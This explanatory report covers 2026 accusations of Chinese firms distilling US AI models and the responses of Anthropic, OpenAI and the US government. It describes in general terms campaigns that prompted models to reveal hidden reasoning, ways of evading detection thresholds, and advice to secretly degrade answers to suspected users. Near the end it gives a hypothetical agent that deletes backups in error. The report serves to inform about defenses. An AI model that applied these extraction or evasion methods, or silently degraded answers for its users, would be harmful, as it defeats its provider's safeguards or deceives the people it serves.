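The first was detection. Anthropic had built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find distillation in API traffic, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It didn't explain the fingerprinting, but the term usually means recognizing a customer by habits that stay the same when they switch accounts. For example, a program might wait 1.5 seconds between requests, ask for answers in the same unusual format, and retry three times after an error. If a new account did all of this an hour after Anthropic banned an old one, Anthropic could reasonably suspect the same operator. Anthropic also built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Judging by its own figures, these seem to matter more than anything it could do with one account at a time.

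Anthropic was also sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This could help particularly on cloud platforms, where Anthropic may see little of what customers do with Claude.

Anthropic had also tightened access controls, with stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It didn't say why people used these routes most, but such programs often come with discounts or free credit, and a university can't easily check what each student does with an account. Stricter checks are likely to be hardest for honest applicants with the least paperwork, such as a start-up with two founders and no office.

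Finally, Anthropic was developing changes to its products, API and models that would make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers. This is difficult because the worked steps that help a pupil follow a solution also help a student model learn. The most promising changes affect things that few customers need, such as the full text of Claude's private reasoning. Anthropic reported on newer measures that autumn.

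### Volume and training

The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how it used the material. Toner was careful about this in her Senate testimony, describing the 16 million as interactions "that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts". A Chinese developer might send Claude thousands of questions to compare its own model with a competitor's, or use Claude to write ordinary software. Either would break Anthropic's access rules, even if the developer never trained a model on the answers.

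Anthropic replies that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. That is persuasive for MiniMax, because Anthropic says it watched the campaign from data collection to the model's launch. For DeepSeek, it described only the nature of the requests and offered no comparable link to a model. Rubric grading and reconstructed reasoning are typical training data, but a team could also collect them for an experiment it later abandoned.

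Lambert also argued that quantity is a crude measure even when a developer does train on the answers. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher model makes the student model worse for no obvious reason, so working out how to use Claude's outputs in another model's training is a research problem. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Sokhansanj suggested that use on such a small scale might be routine among other AI companies. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in a later period, 14 days of July 2026.

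None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. That summer, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to US accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

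Much of the public reaction was about Anthropic's own conduct. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. The settlement is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic, but it doesn't affect whether the company's logs support its claims.

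How strong the evidence needs to be depends on its use. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposed adding the three companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to listed companies. The Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens US interests, and the article argued that the record appeared to meet this fairly low standard. A court would probably want to see the logs if Anthropic sued for damages.

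### The argument for chip controls

Anthropic used the post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It gave three reasons. First, distillation gives Chinese developers another way to close the gap that the controls are supposed to preserve. Second, people who don't know about the distillation see rapid Chinese progress and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. Third, distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so limiting their supply limits distillation as well as ordinary training.

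The second reason depends on how much distillation contributed to Chinese advances. Anthropic wrote that these advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, and DeepSeek's number is low enough to make the claim look doubtful for the best-known of the three companies.

The third needs some qualification. A distiller can collect answers with an ordinary server, because Claude runs on chips in someone else's data center. The distiller's own chips matter when it trains on the answers, but simple imitation takes fairly little computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, training on 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range, would take about $10^{23}$ operations. A thousand advanced chips, each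 doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would finish in about three days. Lambert pointed out that reinforcement learning takes much more computation, because the student model has to generate huge numbers of its own attempts, and another model can't generate them for it.

Chip controls may also encourage distillation. Lambert described distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a company that can't buy enough chips to generate training data can pay for access to Claude instead. He still agreed with Anthropic about the controls. Blocking distillation completely seemed almost impossible to him, and he thought restricting chip sales would have much more effect.

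Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, suggested that Anthropic might have timed its account to build a case against Chinese companies getting more chips, according to TechInformed. In January, the Trump administration had relaxed its policy on selling certain advanced chips to China, according to Just Security.

Anthropic had held this position for some time, however. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted its consistent support for export restrictions. Nearly three months before the post, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. This position still gave Anthropic a reason to present the campaigns as large and important. A later policy paper from Anthropic went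 further, claiming that Chinese developers had come close to American models only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation.

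## The US government's 2026 findings and the sharing of evidence between companies

Anthropic said in February 2026 that other companies had seen some of the same distillers on their platforms. By April it was exchanging evidence about distillers with OpenAI and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. The three companies shared the evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

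According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, the arrangement follows a practice companies already use against hackers, in which whoever detects an attack pattern flags it for the others. Suppose OpenAI learns that a payment card belongs to a reseller and shares a code that identifies the card. If Anthropic finds the same card on 60 of its own accounts, it can start investigating them immediately. Working alone, it might have needed weeks of traffic to notice that the accounts had one owner.

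Sharing evidence of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum looks like a new use for an existing channel, since the Forum had announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese critique of US policy, objects that detecting distillation was never part of the Forum's stated agenda.

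Antitrust law restricts how much competitors can tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow sharing, such as sharing the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down unless they get clearer guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that antitrust law shouldn't block the sharing of cybersecurity information. The author's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the two agencies to issue a similar statement on distillation.

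Sharing evidence also makes the companies' findings less independent. If Google wrongly links a network address to DeepSeek and passes it on, OpenAI and Anthropic may find the address in their own logs and repeat the mistake.

### The White House memorandum

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information indicating "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China" to distill US models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called these entities "China-backed", which suggests state support, but the words quoted from the memorandum describe only where they are based.

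Defense One (2026) pointed out that Kratsios named no companies. In a post on X the same day, he said the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxies". He may have been relying on Anthropic's count, since it had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts two months earlier. On April 24 the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about distillation. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that the department's cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February.

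In NSTM-4, the government committed to telling US AI companies about distillers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). OpenAI had asked for intelligence sharing and best practices in its February memo. NSTM-4 was a policy statement rather than a binding regulation, and the White House announced no sanctions with it.

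Kratsios wrote that distillers' models don't fully replicate the originals but can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost.

### The September advisory

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, and the FBI went much further on September 8. Their joint advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. These figures are vaguer than those in Anthropic's February report, which gave a separate count for each of three companies. The advisory gives no count for DeepSeek alone.

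According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek has run organized campaigns since at least late 2024 to generate synthetic training data for its models, including R1 and V3. They list nine kinds of material that it distilled, including legal work, agentic functions, and creative and occupational writing. They say the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. That inference is weak, because a company can collect billions of tokens and then discard most of them. Just Security had written after NSTM-4 that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer.

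The agencies also say that the training cost in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, about $5.6 million, is misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" obtained by distillation. Including what DeepSeek paid for the data might not change the figure much. If it bought 10 billion tokens at $10 per million (both invented figures), the bill would be $100,000, less than 2% of $5.6 million. The omission is important only if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a US model. The agencies don't estimate that amount, and SecureWorld noted that they present no independent accounting of DeepSeek's costs.

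They add that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as one that Beijing "tacitly encouraged". That is a stronger claim, because a government can know what its companies are doing without encouraging it. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory.

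It is hard to tell how much of this the government found out for itself. Some of it matches what Anthropic had already published, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Other claims, including the list of US models that DeepSeek used, go beyond the companies' February accounts. The NSA could have learned such things from intercepted messages, or the companies could have supplied them privately. In their entry on DeepSeek, the agencies cite only DeepSeek's own report, for the $5.6 million figure. Some of the skills they list have odd names, such as "functional creation optimization". These could be project names translated from Chinese, which would point to evidence from inside DeepSeek, or they could be labels from a program that sorted prompts.

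### Models that came out too late

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 US models came out after the original V3 and R1, and some after mid-2025.

| US models on the list | Released | Next release of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
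| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has never released models with exactly those names, so the agencies probably mean small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

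If "R1 and V3" means the original models, most of the list cannot be right. When DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the only models on the list that existed were GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the small models.

The agencies may have meant the later versions too, since DeepSeek kept the same names for its updates. If so, Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the March update of V3, and Grok 4 to V3.1. Some of the gaps between releases would still be very short. DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks after GPT-5, and updated R1 six days after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4. It released an experimental V3.2 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to the finished V3.2 in December.

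This reading explains how the models could have helped DeepSeek, but not how DeepSeek could have distilled GPT-5 by the middle of 2025. Grok 4, released on July 9, barely fits the agencies' dates, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released too late. If DeepSeek distilled all 12 models, it must have continued until at least the end of September 2025. Perhaps the agencies listed every model that DeepSeek had used by late 2025 but attached dates from an earlier stage of the investigation. Such an error wouldn't make the accusation false, but it would make the list a poor guide to which US model contributed to which DeepSeek model.

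The list also leaves out o1. OpenAI told the House committee in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had extracted its models' reasoning, and o1 was its best-known reasoning model when R1 appeared. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't produce hidden reasoning traces. The allegation that DeepSeek distilled o1 is therefore the one most relevant to the original R1, and either the list is incomplete or the agencies had no evidence for it.

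The agencies may also have listed some models that a company used legitimately. The entry on Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it.

### Watching for unusual usage

The agencies recommend that US AI companies detect suspicious use, alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and compare evidence with other companies.

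For detection, they suggest comparing what a customer pays with what they use. A customer who makes $30 worth of requests in a month on a $20 subscription is probably just a heavy user. If the requests are worth $2,000, several people may be sharing the account, or a program may be running it. They also advise companies to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, since most people start slowly. CyberInsider lists further signs from the advisory, including activity around the clock and one account connecting from many network addresses.

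These signs are better for detecting shared subscriptions than distillation. A programmer who leaves an AI agent working overnight will produce activity around the clock, and a small company whose ten employees share one login will connect from many addresses. The company may be breaking the terms of its subscription, but it isn't training a competing model.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

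The agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less from them. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. CyberInsider adds that a company could send suspicious requests to a less capable model.

These changes affect customers very differently. Suppose a customer asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Gemini could take half of 3 × 4, because the two shorter sides meet at a right angle, or it could use Heron's formula, which needs only the three sides. Both give 6, so an honest customer loses nothing. A student model trained on a random mix of the two methods may have more trouble learning when Gemini uses each one, but the protection is probably weak because the student still receives correct solutions.

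A weaker model does more damage to both. Even a slight loss of quality adds up over a long agent task. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one error spoils the result, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. At 96% per step, it succeeds only about 44% of the time. An innocent customer would see the agent fail on most 20-step tasks, and might blame the instructions or the software around it.

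The agencies don't want companies to tell suspected distillers about the change, because the distillers could then find a way around it. They say companies should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a company has to know who these people are to do so. A doctoral student who tests a model with 20,000 repetitive questions may look like a distiller, and could publish results for a model that no other customer receives.

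Secrecy also keeps the company from seeing its own mistakes. If Google banned customers by mistake, their complaints would show it how often its classifier is wrong. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that a customer who gets weaker answers has "no way to know". These customers may pay for one model and get another, like the customers of a dishonest relay.

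Distillers are better able than ordinary customers to notice when an account gets worse answers, because they already test the quality of the answers they collect. A distiller can check by sending 200 questions with known answers through each of two accounts. If one account gets 180 right and the other 160, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the distiller can move its work to the better account. A small business that uses the model to answer customers' emails would rarely run such a test.

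CyberInsider describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence" cases, which would reduce mistakes, but the advisory's summary uses only the word "suspected". A company could reduce the harm further by making only changes that leave every answer correct, and by not using a weaker model for work such as medical or engineering calculations. SecureWorld points out that honest customers who use a model heavily may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers, even if no company has ever altered one.

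### Comparing records across providers

A distiller can stay below every company's threshold for investigation by splitting its prompts among them. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each investigate any account that sends more than 5,000 prompts a day from one template, and a distiller sends 4,000 to each. The distiller collects 12,000 answers a day without triggering an investigation, but the companies could see the total if they compared templates.

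The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate their records. Aggregators' records would be especially useful, but sharing them could also hurt aggregators the most, since a customer may not want its activity reported to three AI companies. The privacy risk depends on what the companies share. A code computed from a prompt template reveals much less than the prompts, but it stops matching if the distiller rewords the template.

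SecureWorld noted that the agencies don't specify who should organize the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. The Frontier Model Forum already connects some of the largest developers, but a distiller can also access models through cloud platforms and aggregators that don't belong to the forum.

### Legislation, sanctions and export controls

Congress began work on penalties before the White House issued NSTM-4. On April 15, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from US models, and would require a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List of companies that face export restrictions.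 The president could also block the entities' property in the United States.

The bill would require the government to examine how much each developer relies on distillation, which could test the claim about the "core" of Chinese development company by company. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president.

The government had already considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List for a different reason, its alleged support for China's military and intelligence operations, according to *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026). *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel voted in 2025, according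 to a summary of Reuters' reporting by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). A listing on those grounds would not have confirmed the distillation claims, and the delay does not count against them because the administration's reason for it was diplomatic.

In July, senior US officials said that Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions over distillation. The government was also considering whether to label Chinese models a supply-chain risk, which would limit their use by companies that do business with the government, according to *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026). By mid-October, it had added no Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

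A broader export measure took effect on November 19. The Commerce Department now uses a license requirement to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in data centers outside China. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule applies to Chinese companies in general, so it isn't a penalty for DeepSeek's actions, but it could make training on collected answers harder.

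Penalties on particular developers would also affect Americans. Just Security warns that cloud companies would have to check whether their customers had ties to a listed developer, and that blocking a developer's property would raise hard questions for US firms whose products use its models. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so many of those firms may have no dealings with DeepSeek.

### China's response

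The Chinese government has rejected the accusations each time. The day after NSTM-4, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the US claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July, after US officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement*). The ministry argued that US officials were ignoring how soon Chinese models appear after the leading American ones.

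That argument is partly convincing. A developer that releases a model a few weeks after a US competitor releases one can't have built most of it from the new US model's answers. But it could have trained on an older US model's answers, or added the new model's answers in the last stage of training.

The ministry replied to the advisory on September 9, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies around the world use, including American ones. The agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful. The two governments disagree about whether the Chinese companies used false accounts and relays to distill models whose owners had forbidden it. The ministry didn't discuss any account, relay or model on the agencies' lists.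 None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web.

The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, because US companies have distilled Chinese models. Fudan University cites Composer 2, a coding model from the US company that makes the Cursor programming tool. Composer 2 turned out to be based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model for others to download, so building on it was neither distillation nor a way around an access rule. Stanford's Alpaca, another of Fudan's examples, is closer to distillation, since its developers trained it on the outputs of a GPT model.

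The ministry was more direct about access. It called the broad geographic restrictions in US companies' user agreements unfair, and suspected the US government of using the distillation charges to endorse them. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic should sell to customers in China, DeepSeek could still have broken their rules. But the complaint explains why Chinese officials may not regard using a relay as serious misconduct.

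China offered to discuss the matter in an AI dialogue that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold. It also warned that if the United States acted to "contain and suppress" Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation, it would "resolutely take countermeasures". The ministry didn't say what these would be. The month before, it had carried out a similar threat by imposing sanctions in response to a US ban on imports of Chinese drones and new restrictions on 43 Chinese companies over forced labor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

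## Later attempts to extract hidden reasoning and the defenses that followed

On September 30, 2026, three weeks after the US agencies published their advisory, OpenAI disclosed that in July it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot AI but did not accuse DeepSeek. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they had greatly improved their protection of reasoning traces.

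### The July campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The activity grew slowly until July 24 and 25, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit one pattern, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). By July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had "fully disrupted" the operation.

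The users got OpenAI's models to reproduce protected reasoning in visible text. OpenAI said the users had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

*OpenAI Publishes Measures Against the Extraction of AI "Reasoning"* (2026), a Japanese news report by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts rather than successful extractions. They averaged only four per user over two days, so a limit on each account's use would have missed the July users. OpenAI had to recognize them by what their requests had in common.

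It is unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed the campaign. CyberScoop writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on July 1, which would mean it took four weeks to stop it. But OpenAI's phrase, "earliest observed activity", could also mean that it found the July 1 activity in its logs afterward. If OpenAI first noticed the campaign during the surge on July 24, it took four days to stop it.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it did not know whether all the activity was related. Some of the 15,000 users may therefore have worked for another developer, and others may have tried the method out of curiosity after hearing that it worked.

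OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The link can't be established from the method alone, because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August and OpenAI said other companies' models had it too. The accusation fits Anthropic's February report that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But the two companies share evidence about distillers, so OpenAI may have suspected Moonshot partly because Anthropic already did.

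Besides banning accounts, OpenAI fixed the flaw, tightened its controls on new accounts and expanded its network monitoring. It also shared information about the campaign with the Frontier Model Forum.

### What full traces add to training

Distillers can still collect summaries, so hiding the full trace protects the provider only if a student model learns more from the trace than from the summary. OpenAI tested whether it does and reported the results on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

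The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, and its tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI started with two copies of one student model. It trained one copy on the summaries that customers see and the other on the full traces, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. Finally, it ran them on two cybersecurity tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in browsers and other software. OpenAI also varied how much reasoning the students could do on each problem, up to a limit of about 520,000 tokens. Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives these scores:

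| Test | Stage | Reasoning limit (tokens) | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the highest limit, the student trained on full traces did better on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. These traces of defensive work helped a model attack software, and OpenAI concluded that a large collection of traces can transfer skills beyond the tasks in it, even if those tasks were authorized.

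At the limit of 16,000 tokens, however, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. A likely reason is that full traces teach a student to work at length, so it may not reach an answer if it has to stop early, while summaries teach it to be brief. Consistent with this explanation, raising the limit to 520,000 tokens added 22.4 percentage points for the student trained on full traces and only 8.2 for the other. A developer that wants a cheap, quick model might therefore gain little from stealing full traces.

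Reinforcement learning also made up for much of what the summaries lacked on SEC-bench Pro. The student trained on summaries scored about a ninth as high as the other student before reinforcement learning and about four-fifths as high afterward. On ExploitBench, the ratio rose only from 68% to 73%. OpenAI used one student model and one training procedure, and says it will continue with other models and procedures.

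Anthropic found a similar advantage in ordinary programming. It trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic Reports Progress Against Distillation*, an article by Xu Chao (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Both companies want to justify hiding their traces, but both found that full traces are more useful to a developer with plenty of computing power. They also found that a student trained only on summaries can be quite capable.

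### How Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning

Anthropic described its new defenses on October 12 in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The first controls who can use Claude's reasoning and how. Software that uses Claude through the API normally resends the earlier conversation with each new request, and could edit it first. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic stopped API accounts opened after August 31 from making such edits. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organization that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning.

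The second defense is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks extraction attempts. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Xu Chao reports that this is close to the accuracy of the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On September 24 it resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

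Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. To illustrate with invented figures, three trillion tokens at an average of $5 per million would bring in $15 million. Lambert had estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns of February used at most about 400 billion tokens, so distillers' demand for Claude may have grown a lot since then. His estimate and Anthropic's total aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's may cover more companies and a different period.

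Anthropic pointed out that a provider has a financial reason to do nothing about distillation, since defenses are expensive and distillers pay for what they use. This helps explain why distillers might find a less protected provider.

### How OpenAI protects its models' reasoning

The defenses OpenAI described in November build on those in its February memo. They have two layers, one for single requests and one for coordinated campaigns.

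OpenAI trains its models to recognize attempts to extract their reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. After this training, the models must still explain their answers. A pupil who asks why a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, for example, should get a full explanation but not the model's hidden reasoning. One classifier checks incoming requests, and another checks the model's output. The second checks both written answers and the instructions an agent sends to other software, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports.

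OpenAI also changed its API so that GPT-6.2 ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer's software changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

To stop coordinated campaigns, OpenAI looks for connections among accounts and closes whole groups at once. It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer.

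OpenAI advised other developers to save every attack that succeeds and try it again whenever they update their defenses. Otherwise, a change that fixes one weakness could reopen an older one without anyone noticing.

### What the companies measured

According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a reduction of 90% to 99%.

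OpenAI instead reported how often attacks succeeded in internal tests. Six models acted as attackers, using only the information an outside user would have and adapting to the target's responses. When they tried to extract reasoning from earlier requests, they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

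| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Reasoning tokens that distillers obtained | Share of simulated attacks that succeeded |
| Where | Its own platform | Internal tests |
| Result | 10 to 100 times fewer | 54.0% to 0.2%, and 22.9% to 0.9% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | Under 0.1% | No figure published |

The 270-fold drop from 54.0% to 0.2% doesn't mean OpenAI's defenses work better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's number depends on how often distillers try as well as how often they succeed. Suppose distillers make 100,000 attempts, half succeed, and each success yields 2,000 tokens, for a total of 100 million. Later they make only 20,000 attempts, and a quarter succeed. The total falls tenfold, to 10 million tokens, but the success rate, which is what OpenAI's test measures, only halves.

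Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognizes. If the recognized total falls from 1 billion tokens to 50 million, but distillers now get another 100 million in a way Anthropic hasn't noticed, Anthropic would measure a twentyfold improvement when the real one is less than sevenfold. OpenAI doesn't have this problem because it knows about every attack in its own test, but its six attacker models may not find everything that thousands of people would.

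An average success rate can also be misleading. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every prompt has a small chance of working, or that one prompt in 500 always works and the rest always fail. In the second case, a distiller who finds the working prompt can use it thousands of times, and OpenAI would have to catch the distiller by noticing the repetition.

OpenAI's two sets of results also differ in both the model and its defenses. GPT-6 Astra had the defenses it was released with in September, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had newer ones. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from the classifiers or the API. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new defenses to GPT-6 Astra, so its current rate may be well below 54.0%.

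OpenAI didn't publish a false alarm rate, Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes, so it is also hard to know how often the defenses block legitimate requests. A model that refused to explain anything would score 0% on this test. The best outside sign that the defenses work is the November report that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead.

### Distillation from ordinary answers

Neither measure covers distillation that doesn't need hidden reasoning. In its October post, Anthropic wrote of reducing "the amount of data harvested by distillers", but the figure its defenses support is only for reasoning tokens. The companies it accused in February had also collected grades and programming work, and Anthropic said that distillers used Claude to create tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer can collect all three from visible answers.

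Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is fairly mundane. Developers use a model to process and refine data they already have, often using many tokens to produce a few good ones. For example, a developer might ask a model to turn a 50-page discussion of a software bug into a single clear exercise with a solution. The developer wants the exercise and can discard the model's reasoning even if the model reveals it.

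Hidden reasoning may also matter less to a developer that trains its student model further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, after more reinforcement learning, data readily available from current APIs improved students' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI gave its students only a small amount of reinforcement learning, which could be why it still found an advantage for full traces in its experiment.

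OpenAI relies more on its rules to prevent distillation from ordinary answers. Its updated usage policies, which took effect on November 20, ban using its models or their outputs to create training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data, if the purpose is to build a substitute for those models. The policies also explicitly ban attempts to extract protected reasoning.

The ban applies even to someone who does this work for others and never trains a model. That would cover a relay operator who saves customers' conversations and sells them as training data for a competing model. Businesses now need OpenAI's approval in advance to give third parties direct access to its models, but not to build the models into a feature of their own app. These rules make it easier for OpenAI to justify closing an account, but the company still has to find out what the customer is doing. Relay operators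 who already ignore its ban on resale are also unlikely to apply for approval.

### What hidden reasoning costs customers

In a post on a personal blog, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need full traces to supervise agents. He accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is "often the first indicator that an autonomous process is going astray".

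Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. At step 3, the agent wrongly concludes in its reasoning that a folder of backups is a set of duplicates, and at step 9 it deletes the folder. Someone who can read the trace has six steps to stop it. A customer who sees only the agent's actions may not learn of the mistake until the backups are gone. A summary might mention the conclusion about duplicates, or only that the agent is looking for files to remove.

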